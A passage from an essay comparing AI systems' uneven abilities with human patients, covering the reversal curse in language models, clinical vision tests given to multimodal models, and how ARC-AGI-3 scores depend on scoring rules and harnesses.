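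A second experiment tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. The model could name a popular celebrity's mother or father 79 per cent of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it those parents and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son.

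This result is weaker, partly because the researchers tested only the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, so some drop in the other was likely. Many web pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few are about her, and the researchers could not check GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, though Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

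The celebrity scores don't show a crossover with people either. GPT-4 would probably beat almost anyone in both directions, since few people know the parents of several hundred film stars. A test using the invented celebrities could show a crossover, because a person who had learned 30 facts about them would surely get some right in reverse, but Berglund and colleagues did not test people.

### What next-word training rewards

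Most LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. Suppose the training text is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".

1. The model starts by predicting the name. The title is still to come, so this step can teach it only that a sentence may begin with "Daphne Barrington".
2. It then reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of" and gives a probability to each possible next token.
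3. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual title and adjusts the weights to make the title more probable after those words. It reduces the quantity −log p(title | name), where p(title | name) is the probability of the title given the name.
4. The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" depends on a different quantity, p(name | title), and no step has rewarded the model for raising it.

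Berglund and colleagues call this process "myopic". Storing something about Daphne under the title too would be sensible, but it would not improve any prediction that the training procedure scores. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training texts most influence a model's answers. Texts that mentioned two things in the same order as the question had far more influence than texts that reversed the order.

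Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even trillions of tokens of training data leave many facts in one order only, because most facts are rare. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping chosen strings such as names intact in the backwards copy. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that models with a different training objective were much less affected. On one reversal task, GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80 per cent, while Llama scored zero.

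### The same fact in context and in weights

The failure nearly disappears when the fact is in the model's prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact in the prompt, with three worked examples of the task, and asked for it in reverse. The GPT-3 models were almost always right, including the one with 350 million parameters.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more carefully with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave the model Berglund's whole data set of invented celebrities, either through fine-tuning or in its prompt, then tested whether it could pick the correct name over three wrong ones. With the data set in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning it scored close to zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it always chose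 names that had been the answers during training.

So the same model can reverse a fact when it is reading it, but not when the fact is stored only in its weights. The patients HM and KF showed a similar split, which persuaded psychologists that people have two memory stores with different properties. But Gemini had lost neither store. It could recall the fact in the trained direction and could reverse facts that it read, yet it couldn't reverse the fact it recalled. We therefore can't explain the failure by saying that the model doesn't understand what "is" means.

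The contrast was smaller in Lampinen's other tests. Putting the facts in context helped less when they were comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning alone also did better than chance at reversal when the facts belonged to a coherent body of knowledge, built from 110 real categories of animals and objects disguised with invented words. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" from another fact, such as that eagles have wings. The researchers tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash, though others have found both the failure after fine-tuning and the success in context in several models.

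### Word order or meaning

A model might also fail to answer "Who is B's father?" because it has not learned how "father" relates to "son". In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this explanation from one based on word order. They trained networks from scratch, mostly about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on statements about invented people. Most of the training data included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but for 500 test groups of people it included only the first form.

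Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on statements such as "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires inverting the relation, but B still comes after A, as in training. With suitable training, the networks got more than 95 per cent of these questions right. They did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", which keeps the relation but requires going from B to A. The same gap appeared with friendship, which is mutual and so has no separate inverse to learn. When the training text gave people's jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), the gap almost disappeared. These results strongly suggest that word order is the cause, at least in networks this small. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether this holds for models pretrained on ordinary text.

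Zhu and colleagues' networks also showed something close to a textbook double dissociation. After training on 2,000 groups of people, a network could infer unstated relations from its weights with over 95 per cent accuracy, but got almost none right when the facts were about new people and appeared in the prompt. With much larger training sets the pattern reversed. Accuracy in context passed 95 per cent on sentence completion, while accuracy from the weights had fallen below 5 per cent by 200,000 groups. The networks had the same architecture but different amounts of training data, though a neuropsychologist who saw only the scores might well have concluded that they were built differently. Zhu and colleagues think the larger sets contained too many names for the network to memorise, and adding layers recovered much of the lost accuracy.

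### Teaching a model to reverse

The simplest remedy is to add the reversed statements to the fine-tuning data. Lampinen and colleagues did this by having an LLM read the training texts in context and write out what followed from them, including the reversals. Gemini's accuracy on reversed questions about the celebrities then rose to about the level it reached when given the texts in context.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to overcome the curse without training on reversed statements. They added training sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. They prove that this helps in a one-layer transformer with some of its weights fixed.

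A toy version with one couple shows why. In it, the network's weights form a table, and each cell sets how strongly a name in the question supports a name as the answer. Separate weights for "husband" and "wife" determine which spouse the question is about.

| | "Alice" in the question | "Bob" in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 (bridge) | ? |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 (Alice's husband is Bob) | 1 (bridge) |

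Many tables would fit the training sentences, but training this kind of network tends to produce the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows and columns repeat each other. Without the bridge, the two cells marked "bridge" are 0. The norm is then 1 if the unknown cell is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the cell stays at 0 and the network never connects Bob to Alice. With the bridge, the norm is about 2.24 if the unknown cell is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the network fills in the missing fact.

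Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 invented couples. Its accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50 per cent. "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in this model, so they had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead. If the model already treats "Alice's husband" as Bob, training on this sentence amounts to teaching it the reversed fact, that Bob's wife is Alice. The results also depended heavily on the names. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10 per cent for names of three tokens.

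Another approach is to stop training from left to right. A masked diffusion model learns by restoring randomly hidden words, using the text on both sides. By restoring "Power" in "[hidden] is Knowledge", it practises getting from the second term to the first. This seems to explain why such models reverse facts better, but Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the reversed question, "Knowledge is [hidden]", puts the clue before the blank, an arrangement the model has not practised.

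Their answer is that the support a word gives to a candidate answer is the product of two factors:

support = attention to the word × stored evidence

In a one-layer model with a suitable way of encoding position, the stored evidence that "Knowledge" suggests "Power" is the same wherever the words appear. Only the attention depends on position, and it tends to be similar whichever word comes first. In one-layer experiments, diffusion models trained on only one order answered 34 to 56 per cent of reversed questions correctly, while an autoregressive model answered none correctly. The diffusion model's score ranged from 11.5 per cent to almost 100 per cent depending on how it encoded position.

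The proofs cover only one layer, but Jeon and colleagues found the signs their theory predicts in LLaDA and Dream, two large diffusion models. During training in one direction, LLaDA's probability of a correct reversed answer rose but stayed below the probability for the trained direction.

### One memory or two

These remedies may change what a model answers without giving it a unified memory of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two types of training with hidden words. One was the fill-in-the-blank training of models such as BERT, an older language model that reads in both directions. The other kept an ordinary next-word model but showed it each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence. Most facts appeared as both "A is B" and "B is A", but the test facts appeared only as "A is B". The researchers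 then repeated the training without ever hiding A, so the model never had to work out A from B.

| Test facts | Fill-in-the-blank | Next-word with hidden copies | Training that never hid A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column suggests that the models did not learn a general rule that facts can be reversed. Seeing many other facts in both directions did not help unless the models were also trained to predict A.

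Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity. If a model stored a fact as one memory, its activity should be similar when it recalls the fact forwards and backwards, but the two patterns were far apart. A simple classifier also could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. In the next-word model, the reverse looked no more closely related to the original than an arbitrary fact did. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. They acknowledge that their classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link remains possible. Their models were also fairly small, the largest being a version of Google's Gemma with four billion parameters.

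This is compatible with Jeon's analysis, although Jeon describes shared storage. In that analysis, the evidence the two arrangements share leads from B to A, and the evidence from A to B is a different entry in the table.

None of the 2026 experiments used a frontier model. Only the original failure is supported by evidence from models of widely different sizes, and it is unknown how well the remedies would work at the scale of a commercial system.

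### Backward recall in people

People have trouble with reversed sequences too. We recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found lists harder to recall in reverse. Some psychologists think forward and backward recall rely on different processes, partly because changing the visual layout of the material affects only backward recall.

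Most people can recite the alphabet backwards if they take their time. Asked which letter comes before Q, many will run through "N, O, P, Q" and read off the answer. They recall part of the sequence in its usual order and then reverse it, much as an LLM can reverse a fact once it is in context. GPT-3 did no better than chance in the reverse direction, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark.

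The alphabet is also a poor comparison for "A is B", because it is a long sequence, not a pair. Psychologists have studied pairs directly by having people memorise unrelated words together, then giving them one word as a cue for the other. In 2002, the psychologist Michael Kahana compared two accounts of such memories. In one, a person forms separate links from A to B and from B to A, which may differ in strength. In the other, the person forms a single association that works in both directions. People recall pairs about equally well in both directions, and recalling a pair in one direction strongly predicts recalling it in the other. Kahana took this as support for a single association, or at least for two links of nearly equal strength.

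People are slower and less accurate at recalling lists backwards, but they can overcome this by recalling the list forwards. With pairs, which are a closer match to "A is B", they show little or no asymmetry. The human difficulty is therefore at most distantly related to the reversal curse, rather than a milder form of it.

However, people and models learn under different conditions. Someone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a film can look back at her name after reading the title and think about the two together. An autoregressive model isn't rewarded for doing this during training. Lampinen's remedy adds a similar step by having a model reason through the texts and then training on the result.

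### What a repair implies about kinds

Of the rival explanations for an uneven profile, different training fits the reversal curse best, since suitable practice closes much of the gap. Ma's Llama model learned to reverse half of its new facts after training on some extra sentences about married couples, with no change to its architecture. Diffusion models are also transformers, but they escape much of the problem because they have a different training objective. If the curse were a sign of a different kind of mind, a model would have to change kinds when it lost the failure, which is hard to believe of the Llama model.

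The failure may still mark out a narrower kind. If a system learned a fact by next-word prediction, from texts that gave it in one order only, it will probably fail on the reverse. This held in GPT-3 at every size that Berglund and colleagues tested, and in Llama, Gemini and Gemma. On Khalidi's account, a kind should support reliable generalisations like this one. But this kind would separate some language models from others, not AI systems from people.

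A narrower version of the profile argument holds up better: LLMs store facts differently from us, as one-way entries that they look up from a particular cue. The failure itself is weaker evidence for this than the models' behavior after the repair, when they gave more correct answers but still seemed to hold two unconnected entries. A person who stored the two directions as separate links would show the same pattern, so the argument also depends on Kahana's evidence that people's recall in the two directions is correlated.

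Even then, humans may be the unusual ones. Berglund and colleagues mention research on other primates, which often learn that A is followed by B but fail to make the association when B comes first. The title of one such study calls reversible reference "a potential singularity of the human brain". If that is right, monkeys and autoregressive LLMs both lack an ability that people have, but nobody would classify them as one kind of mind for that reason.

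## Object recognition with failures on simple visual comparisons

AI systems are easier to compare with patients on vision than on memory, because neurologists have standard vision tests and records of how healthy people score on them. In 2024 Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs gave a large set of these tests to three AI models. Their study appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and later in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, the models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at tasks that seem much simpler, such as comparing the lengths of lines.

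The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the best available at the time. All three are visual language models, meaning LLMs that accept images as well as text.

### The tests

Of the 51 tests, 29 came from five clinical batteries, including the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery. The other 22 came from MindSet: Vision, a collection of images based on well-known psychology experiments. Most of the images can't have been in the models' training data, because the researchers scanned them from clinical booklets or generated them with software. They also sent each question as a separate request so that no answer could influence the next.

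They sorted the tests into three levels of vision:

- Low-level vision (7 tests) registers simple properties such as length, size and orientation. One test shows two circles, each with a small gap, and asks whether the gaps are in the same place.
- Mid-level vision (27 tests) groups lines into shapes and separates one shape from another, as when someone reads three letters printed on top of each other.
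- High-level vision (17 tests) recognises things, such as a bear from its silhouette.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs considered the views of 11 other vision scientists in this sorting, which they describe as a rough guide. For comparison with people, they used published scores for 24 tests and recruited 60 adults online to take the other 27.

### Two standard deviations

Clinicians judge a patient's score by how far it lies from the average of healthy people:

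z = (patient's score − average healthy score) / standard deviation of healthy scores

The standard deviation measures how widely healthy people's scores are spread. A patient whose z is below −2 has a clinically significant impairment. One of the 51 tests had no published standard deviation, which left 50. If healthy scores follow a bell curve, about 2 per cent of healthy people score that low on any one test, so a healthy person who took all 50 would do so about once.

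| Model | Tests with z below −2 | Tests with z above +2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16 | 2 |

On average, the models did slightly better than people on the high-level tests and much worse on the low-level and mid-level ones. On a scale where 0 means human accuracy, their low-level scores were 0.39 below their high-level scores, and their mid-level scores were 0.32 below. The widest gap, 0.70, was between their scores for naming plainly drawn objects and for handling shapes that overlap or hide each other.

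On two tests, all three models picked the wrong answer more often than they would have by guessing. In one, the target was a circle partly hidden behind a square. People see a whole circle continuing behind the square, so they say a whole circle resembles the target more than a circle with a notch cut out. The models mostly chose the notched circle, which is closer to what is drawn.

That question has no right answer, and neither do those in four other tests, so all five give full marks for choosing as people do. A low score on them shows that an AI differs from us, but it hardly justifies calling the difference a deficit.

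The three models also had similar profiles, so the pattern was not specific to one company's model. Across the tests, the correlation between any two models was above 0.79, where 1 would mean the tests fell in the same order for both. But the companies train on much the same images and captions from the web, so we would expect similar profiles whether or not the models form a cognitive kind.

### A thin crossover

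To show a crossover, doing better than people at some tasks and worse at others, the models would have to clearly beat people on some tests. They did so on only one or two out of 50. This is partly because clinical tests are meant to be easy for healthy people, so many of them leave no room for a superhuman score. If healthy adults average 95 per cent on a test, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a score below 87 counts as an impairment, but a score two standard deviations above the average would be 103 per cent, which is impossible.

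The models' small lead in recognition may not come from vision either. Tangtartharakul and Storrs point out that people sometimes recognise an object but can't find the word for it, and that people get tired. So we can't rule out from these tests that the models see roughly as we do, but with less of some general visual resource. Their uneven results would then be a resource artefact, which requires only that naming objects is less demanding than simple visual comparisons. That may be true of a system that learned to see from captions, even though comparing two lines feels effortless to us.

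### Patients with visual agnosia

*Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG* defines visual agnosia as a severe difficulty in recognising everyday objects that doesn't come from poor eyesight, memory or language. In the apperceptive form, the damage affects the stage at which the brain processes basic visual features. The brain is usually thought to use those features to recognise objects, so damage at this stage should impair recognition too.

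Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 left DF, a much-studied patient described in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, with trouble telling apart shapes, orientations and distances. She recognises objects poorly as a result, although she sees colour and texture normally. Her diagnosis is visual form agnosia. Storrs told the University of Auckland that a person with the models' scores would probably get the same diagnosis, but that such patients usually have difficulty with objects too. People who lose only one visual function usually lose a complex one, such as face processing.

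LG, who has had agnosia since childhood, also fits the usual account. *Training-induced recovery of low-level vision followed by mid-level perceptual improvements* reports that training restored some of his low-level vision before his mid-level perception improved. Before training, he made no mistakes with 180 simple shapes on the overlapping figures test of the Birmingham battery, but 16 with 180 letters.

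The models recognise objects without the judgements that are supposed to support recognition, so the order of dependence looks reversed in them. The case of KF, who learned normally with hardly any short-term memory, refuted a theory of human memory in much the same way. The models show that a system can learn to recognise objects without being able to make these simple comparisons, but they can't refute a theory of human vision because they aren't human.

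Some patients come close to this pattern, though Storrs calls it "incredibly rare" in people. The review *Interpreting the orientation of objects* describes Z., a patient whom the ophthalmologist Friedrich Best reported in 1917. Z. could recognise objects but couldn't tell "n" from "u" or say which way a hand was pointing. He could also identify the face in a portrait, apparently of the Kaiser, without being able to say whether it was upright, though he may well have recognised the Kaiser by other clues.

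In *Intact reading in patients with profound early visual dysfunction*, Yong, Warren and colleagues (2013) asked two patients with posterior cortical atrophy, a degenerative disease that attacks the back of the brain, to tell squares from slightly oblong shapes. On the hardest version, which healthy people get entirely right, one patient, FOL, scored 9 out of 20 and the other, CLA, scored 14, while guessing would give 10. Yet FOL read 97 of 100 words correctly and CLA read all of them. CLA recognized objects much less well than she read, identifying only 10 of 20 photographed from ordinary angles and none from unusual ones.

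Yong and colleagues attribute this to an intact store of word forms or an intact ability to process all of a word's letters at once. They also mention the suggestion that years of reading specialise part of the visual system for words. If so, long practice with one category can let a person keep recognising things in it when general vision fails. An AI model has had similar practice with nameable objects.

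Other patients have trouble with tasks the models do well. *Visual Agnosia for Line Drawings and Silhouettes* (Hiraoka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2009) describes a woman who recognised real objects and photographs of them but not drawings or silhouettes, which the models named easily. She could copy a drawing precisely without knowing what it showed. *Visual Perception and Fixation Patterns in an Individual with Ventral Simultanagnosia* describes MH, who judged the orientation of lines quickly and confidently but was somewhat below average at naming objects. Like the models, she did badly with overlapping figures, one of which she called "just a lot of lines".

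The models' profile would be very unusual in a person, but each part of it has been observed in at least one person. The profile is therefore weaker evidence of a different kind of mind than Storrs's remark about its rarity might suggest.

### Chatbots on a dementia test

In a December 2024 *BMJ* study, the neurologist Roy Dayan and his colleagues took the comparison with patients too literally. They gave several chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test doctors use to screen for early dementia. A person who scores below 26 out of 30 may have mild cognitive impairment. GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude 25, and Gemini 1.0 only 16. All did poorly on the visual and spatial parts, which include drawing a clock.

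The researchers concluded that nearly all the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tend to do worse. The *BMJ* publishes light-hearted research at Christmas, and the comparison with ageing is partly a joke. The comparison fails because chatbots do not decline with age. A low score suggests dementia in a person because she probably used to score higher and doctors know which diseases lower the score. Gemini 1.0 has had the same weights since its release, and it did worse than its successor because Google built a better model.

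Tangtartharakul and Storrs use the clinical threshold more carefully. They take a z-score below −2 to mean only that a model performed far below healthy adults on that test, and they don't infer that anything inside it is broken. Diagnosing a model with visual form agnosia would add no information to the scores, because doctors use that diagnosis to indicate brain damage.

### Captions, naming and prompts

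Selective reporting is less of a problem here than for most strange AI failures, because the researchers used whole test batteries that other people had designed for humans. They left out a few tests that did not suit the models, such as drawing tasks and moving images.

Differences in training are a more serious rival explanation. Storrs suggests that the web has plenty of images with captions naming the objects in them, but few captions that precisely describe the size, shape and position of lines. Children don't get captions either, but they practice judging size and position by reaching for things and walking around them.

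The test format may also have favoured recognition. Some tests require naming, and most of the others require comparing images. Naming accounts for 10 of the 17 high-level tests, 12 of the 27 mid-level ones and none of the 7 low-level ones. The models excelled on exactly the ten high-level naming tests. Six of the seven low-level tests require comparing separate images, so low scores on those six could come from trouble with comparing images rather than with judging lines. The seventh requires judging whether two lines in a single image are parallel.

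The mid-level tests give a cleaner comparison. In one pair of tests, the models had to name three letters side by side and then three letters that overlapped. Both tests used the same format and alphabet. The models matched people when the letters were apart and did considerably worse when they overlapped. The format can't explain this drop, but too little training on overlapping letters might.

Another worry is that the researchers used a fixed set of prompts and did not look for wordings that would help the models. This is fair in that clinicians also follow a script, but the script has to fit the test. According to the preprint's supplement, the researchers introduced all 11 tests from the Leuven Perceptual Organization Test by telling the model that a line drawing was embedded in one of three other images, which describes only some of those tests. A person who read this before matching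 textures might also be confused. Each test had five questions, so misunderstanding one lowers the score by 20 percentage points.

The models could also be detecting these relations but failing to report them. Tangtartharakul and Storrs cite research on open models suggesting that the part that processes images does register relations such as relative length, but the part that writes the answer can't use them well without more training. If that is true of the commercial models, they resemble the language models that tracked grammar but couldn't answer questions about it.

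Tangtartharakul and Storrs predicted that small updates to models trained on images and captions would probably not remove the deficits. They thought special training or letting a model write code to measure the lines would remove them, though using code would make the model even less like us.

### Vision in the models of 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the 51 tests on newer models, but other tests of simple vision give some idea of what has changed. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 388 questions of 22 types, such as matching shapes and following lines through a tangle, based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. Adults averaged 94.1 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7 per cent and was roughly 20 points behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. On fine discriminations such as finding the odd shape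 out, people scored 92.3 per cent, Gemini 46.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 27.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 14.3.

Chen and colleagues call this an "inverted profile of competence", because the same Gemini model scored 92.8 per cent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images from 30 subjects, which few adults could do. The clinical tests do not show such a wide crossover, but this one is mostly between knowledge and vision, since an earlier model answered 42.9 per cent of the MMMU questions correctly without seeing the images.

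Newer models do better on at least some tests. In *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53.1, while 17 other models averaged 26.8.

The remaining failures seem to come more from keeping track of many objects than from judging one. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on pictures of scattered shapes. The model counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5 per cent of pictures, and when shown a single shape, it could say whether it was, for example, a parallelogram 95.9 per cent of the time. But when it had to count only one kind of shape, such as the parallelograms, it was right in only 72.0 per cent of pictures. Tangtartharakul and Storrs had similarly suggested in 2025 that the models might have difficulty representing several objects at once without mixing up their features.

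Models score far worse on tasks that require looking back at the picture repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 17 such tasks with five questions each, including one about the order in which lines intersect. GPT-5.5 answered 9 of the 85 questions (10.6 per cent) correctly, and 2 without the pictures. Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5 per cent correctly, and three people averaged 96.1 per cent.

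Not every test, however, can show the size of the gap between people and AI models. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, kept a question only if three people independently got it right, and then removed the questions that AI models had already mastered. The set is therefore easy for people and hard for models by design. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, got the highest overall score, 65.6 per cent, with credit for a question if any of three attempts was correct. It also had the best counting score of the eight models tested, but that was only 27.5 per cent, compared with its 83.4 per cent on fine discrimination. Even among questions filtered to be hard for models, the failures were concentrated in some abilities.

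Another lasting difference from people is that models favor what is literally in the image. *CueClash* (2026) asked models about spatial relations in scenes with depth, such as whether an object would fit into a space. Claude Opus 5.5 and other frontier models tended to answer according to the flat picture. A space that recedes from the viewer looks narrower than it is, and the models judged that objects would not fit there when they would. Most of the effect disappeared when the models received the scene as a top-down map with coordinates, so the difficulty was in extracting the layout from the picture, not in reasoning about space.

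*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared models with published data on how people complete broken outlines and group similar items. Most models did not group as people do, and the more accurate ones were not reliably more human-like. But the best commercial models agreed with people about shape at least as well as people agree with each other, while others of the same class did not. The paper attributes this difference to how developers train a model, not to its accuracy or size.

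If that is right, the 2024 profile supports a conclusion only about the models that Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested, which is that they recognised objects without relying on the comparisons a person can make at a glance. It does not show that AI vision is a distinct kind, because two models with similar overall abilities can differ in whether they group shapes as people do.

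## Hard mathematics solved and simple puzzles failed

AI models also fail at simple tasks while succeeding at difficult ones outside vision. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In July 2026 the same model scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that members of the public can finish without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the low score puzzled the company too.

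Proving the conjecture while failing a puzzle game looks like a clear example of uneven ability, since a mathematician who could do the first could presumably do the second. Within two months, a newer model had closed most of the gap, so the example also shows how quickly such gaps can close.

### How the word "jagged" changed

People often call such profiles "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) links the word to a 2023 field experiment on management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. Dell'Acqua's team called the border between these tasks a "jagged technological frontier". The word described which tasks AI helped with, which would help a manager decide when to use a chatbot, and implied nothing about the chatbot's mind.

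Karpathy later wrote of "jagged intelligence", applying "jagged" to the system itself. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* goes further and infers from failures on simple word problems that any world models inside AI systems are "not like ours". It describes an Apple study in which every model tested did substantially worse when the researchers added irrelevant details to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The size doesn't matter, so the answer is 190.

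In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) call a profile "jagged" if it is not human-like. This is close to the definition here, but it makes it easy to mistake a claim about scores for a claim about minds.

### What a profile has to be measured against

A model has a jagged profile if, under the same conditions, it does better than people on one test and unexpectedly does worse than them on another. Uneven scores alone are not enough. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent on a vocabulary test and 50 per cent on a test of mental rotation. If people get the same scores, the model has an ordinary human profile.

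Researchers also need to settle on a list of abilities before they see the results. Otherwise they can make anyone look jagged by dividing tasks finely enough. If knowing each country's capital counts as a separate ability, most people have a very jagged profile.

The scales have to be comparable too. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a high-jumper who has cleared 85 per cent of her attempts. We learn little about her ability from this unless we know how high the bar was. They therefore rate how much each test question demands of 18 capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. Most adults could meet a demand at level 1, but only a small minority could meet one at level 5. An LLM rates the questions using rubrics that human experts wrote. Using an LLM to judge the difficulty of questions for LLMs is slightly odd, but the method does at least provide a measure of difficulty.

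GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent (OpenAI reports 98) on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems that goes up to research level. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the setup that ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, uses to compare companies. These scores don't show that Astra is 35 points worse at puzzles than at mathematics, because only the FrontierMath score is the share of problems solved.

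### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell, but no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's own paper, explains that the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go" so that players could not rely on cultural knowledge. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones.

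The score depends on how few actions the player needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for a level:

level score = min(1.15, (human actions / model's actions)²)

The human figure is the median for people who finished that level on their first time playing the game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels carry more weight, as in this invented example.

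| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | Unfinished | 0 |

The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 4 out of a possible 15, so the model scores 27 per cent even though it finished four of the five levels. Another rule stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent could solve every game and score only 25 per cent if it needed twice as many actions as people.

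ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the environments, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100 per cent. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. Alberto writes in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90 per cent, but this procedure doesn't guarantee that. Many people who finish a level need more actions than the median, and they lose credit quickly because the formula squares the ratio of the median to their own number of actions.

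### One model and two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

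| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did much better with the adapter and its reasoning set to "none" than it did with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and corrects a comparison that TNW had helped to spread. Many people had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

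GPT-5.6 Sol also did better when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI raised the model's score to 38.3 per cent with two settings, one that kept its reasoning between moves and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI calls this a tripling, but a rise from 7.8 per cent would be nearly fivefold, so the company may have started from a score on a different set of games.

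The adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment ago. A model on the Standard harness has to work out from its notes what it was doing, much like HM with a notebook. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should cope with this. It may be right, but few people would do well under the same conditions.

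With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The human median also makes people look slightly better than they were, because it excludes those who gave up on a level. On this evidence, Astra is strong in mathematics and has no weakness at the games. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they could finish a game, and acknowledges that this did not happen.

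Astra may still play differently from us. It took notes in a shorthand it made up during the games, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and wrote plans almost as lines of code. Few human players do this, though someone who could remember only her own notes might. The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game. Astra needed little experience of each game but a lot of computation, which the formula doesn't count.

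### Was it the puzzles or the format?

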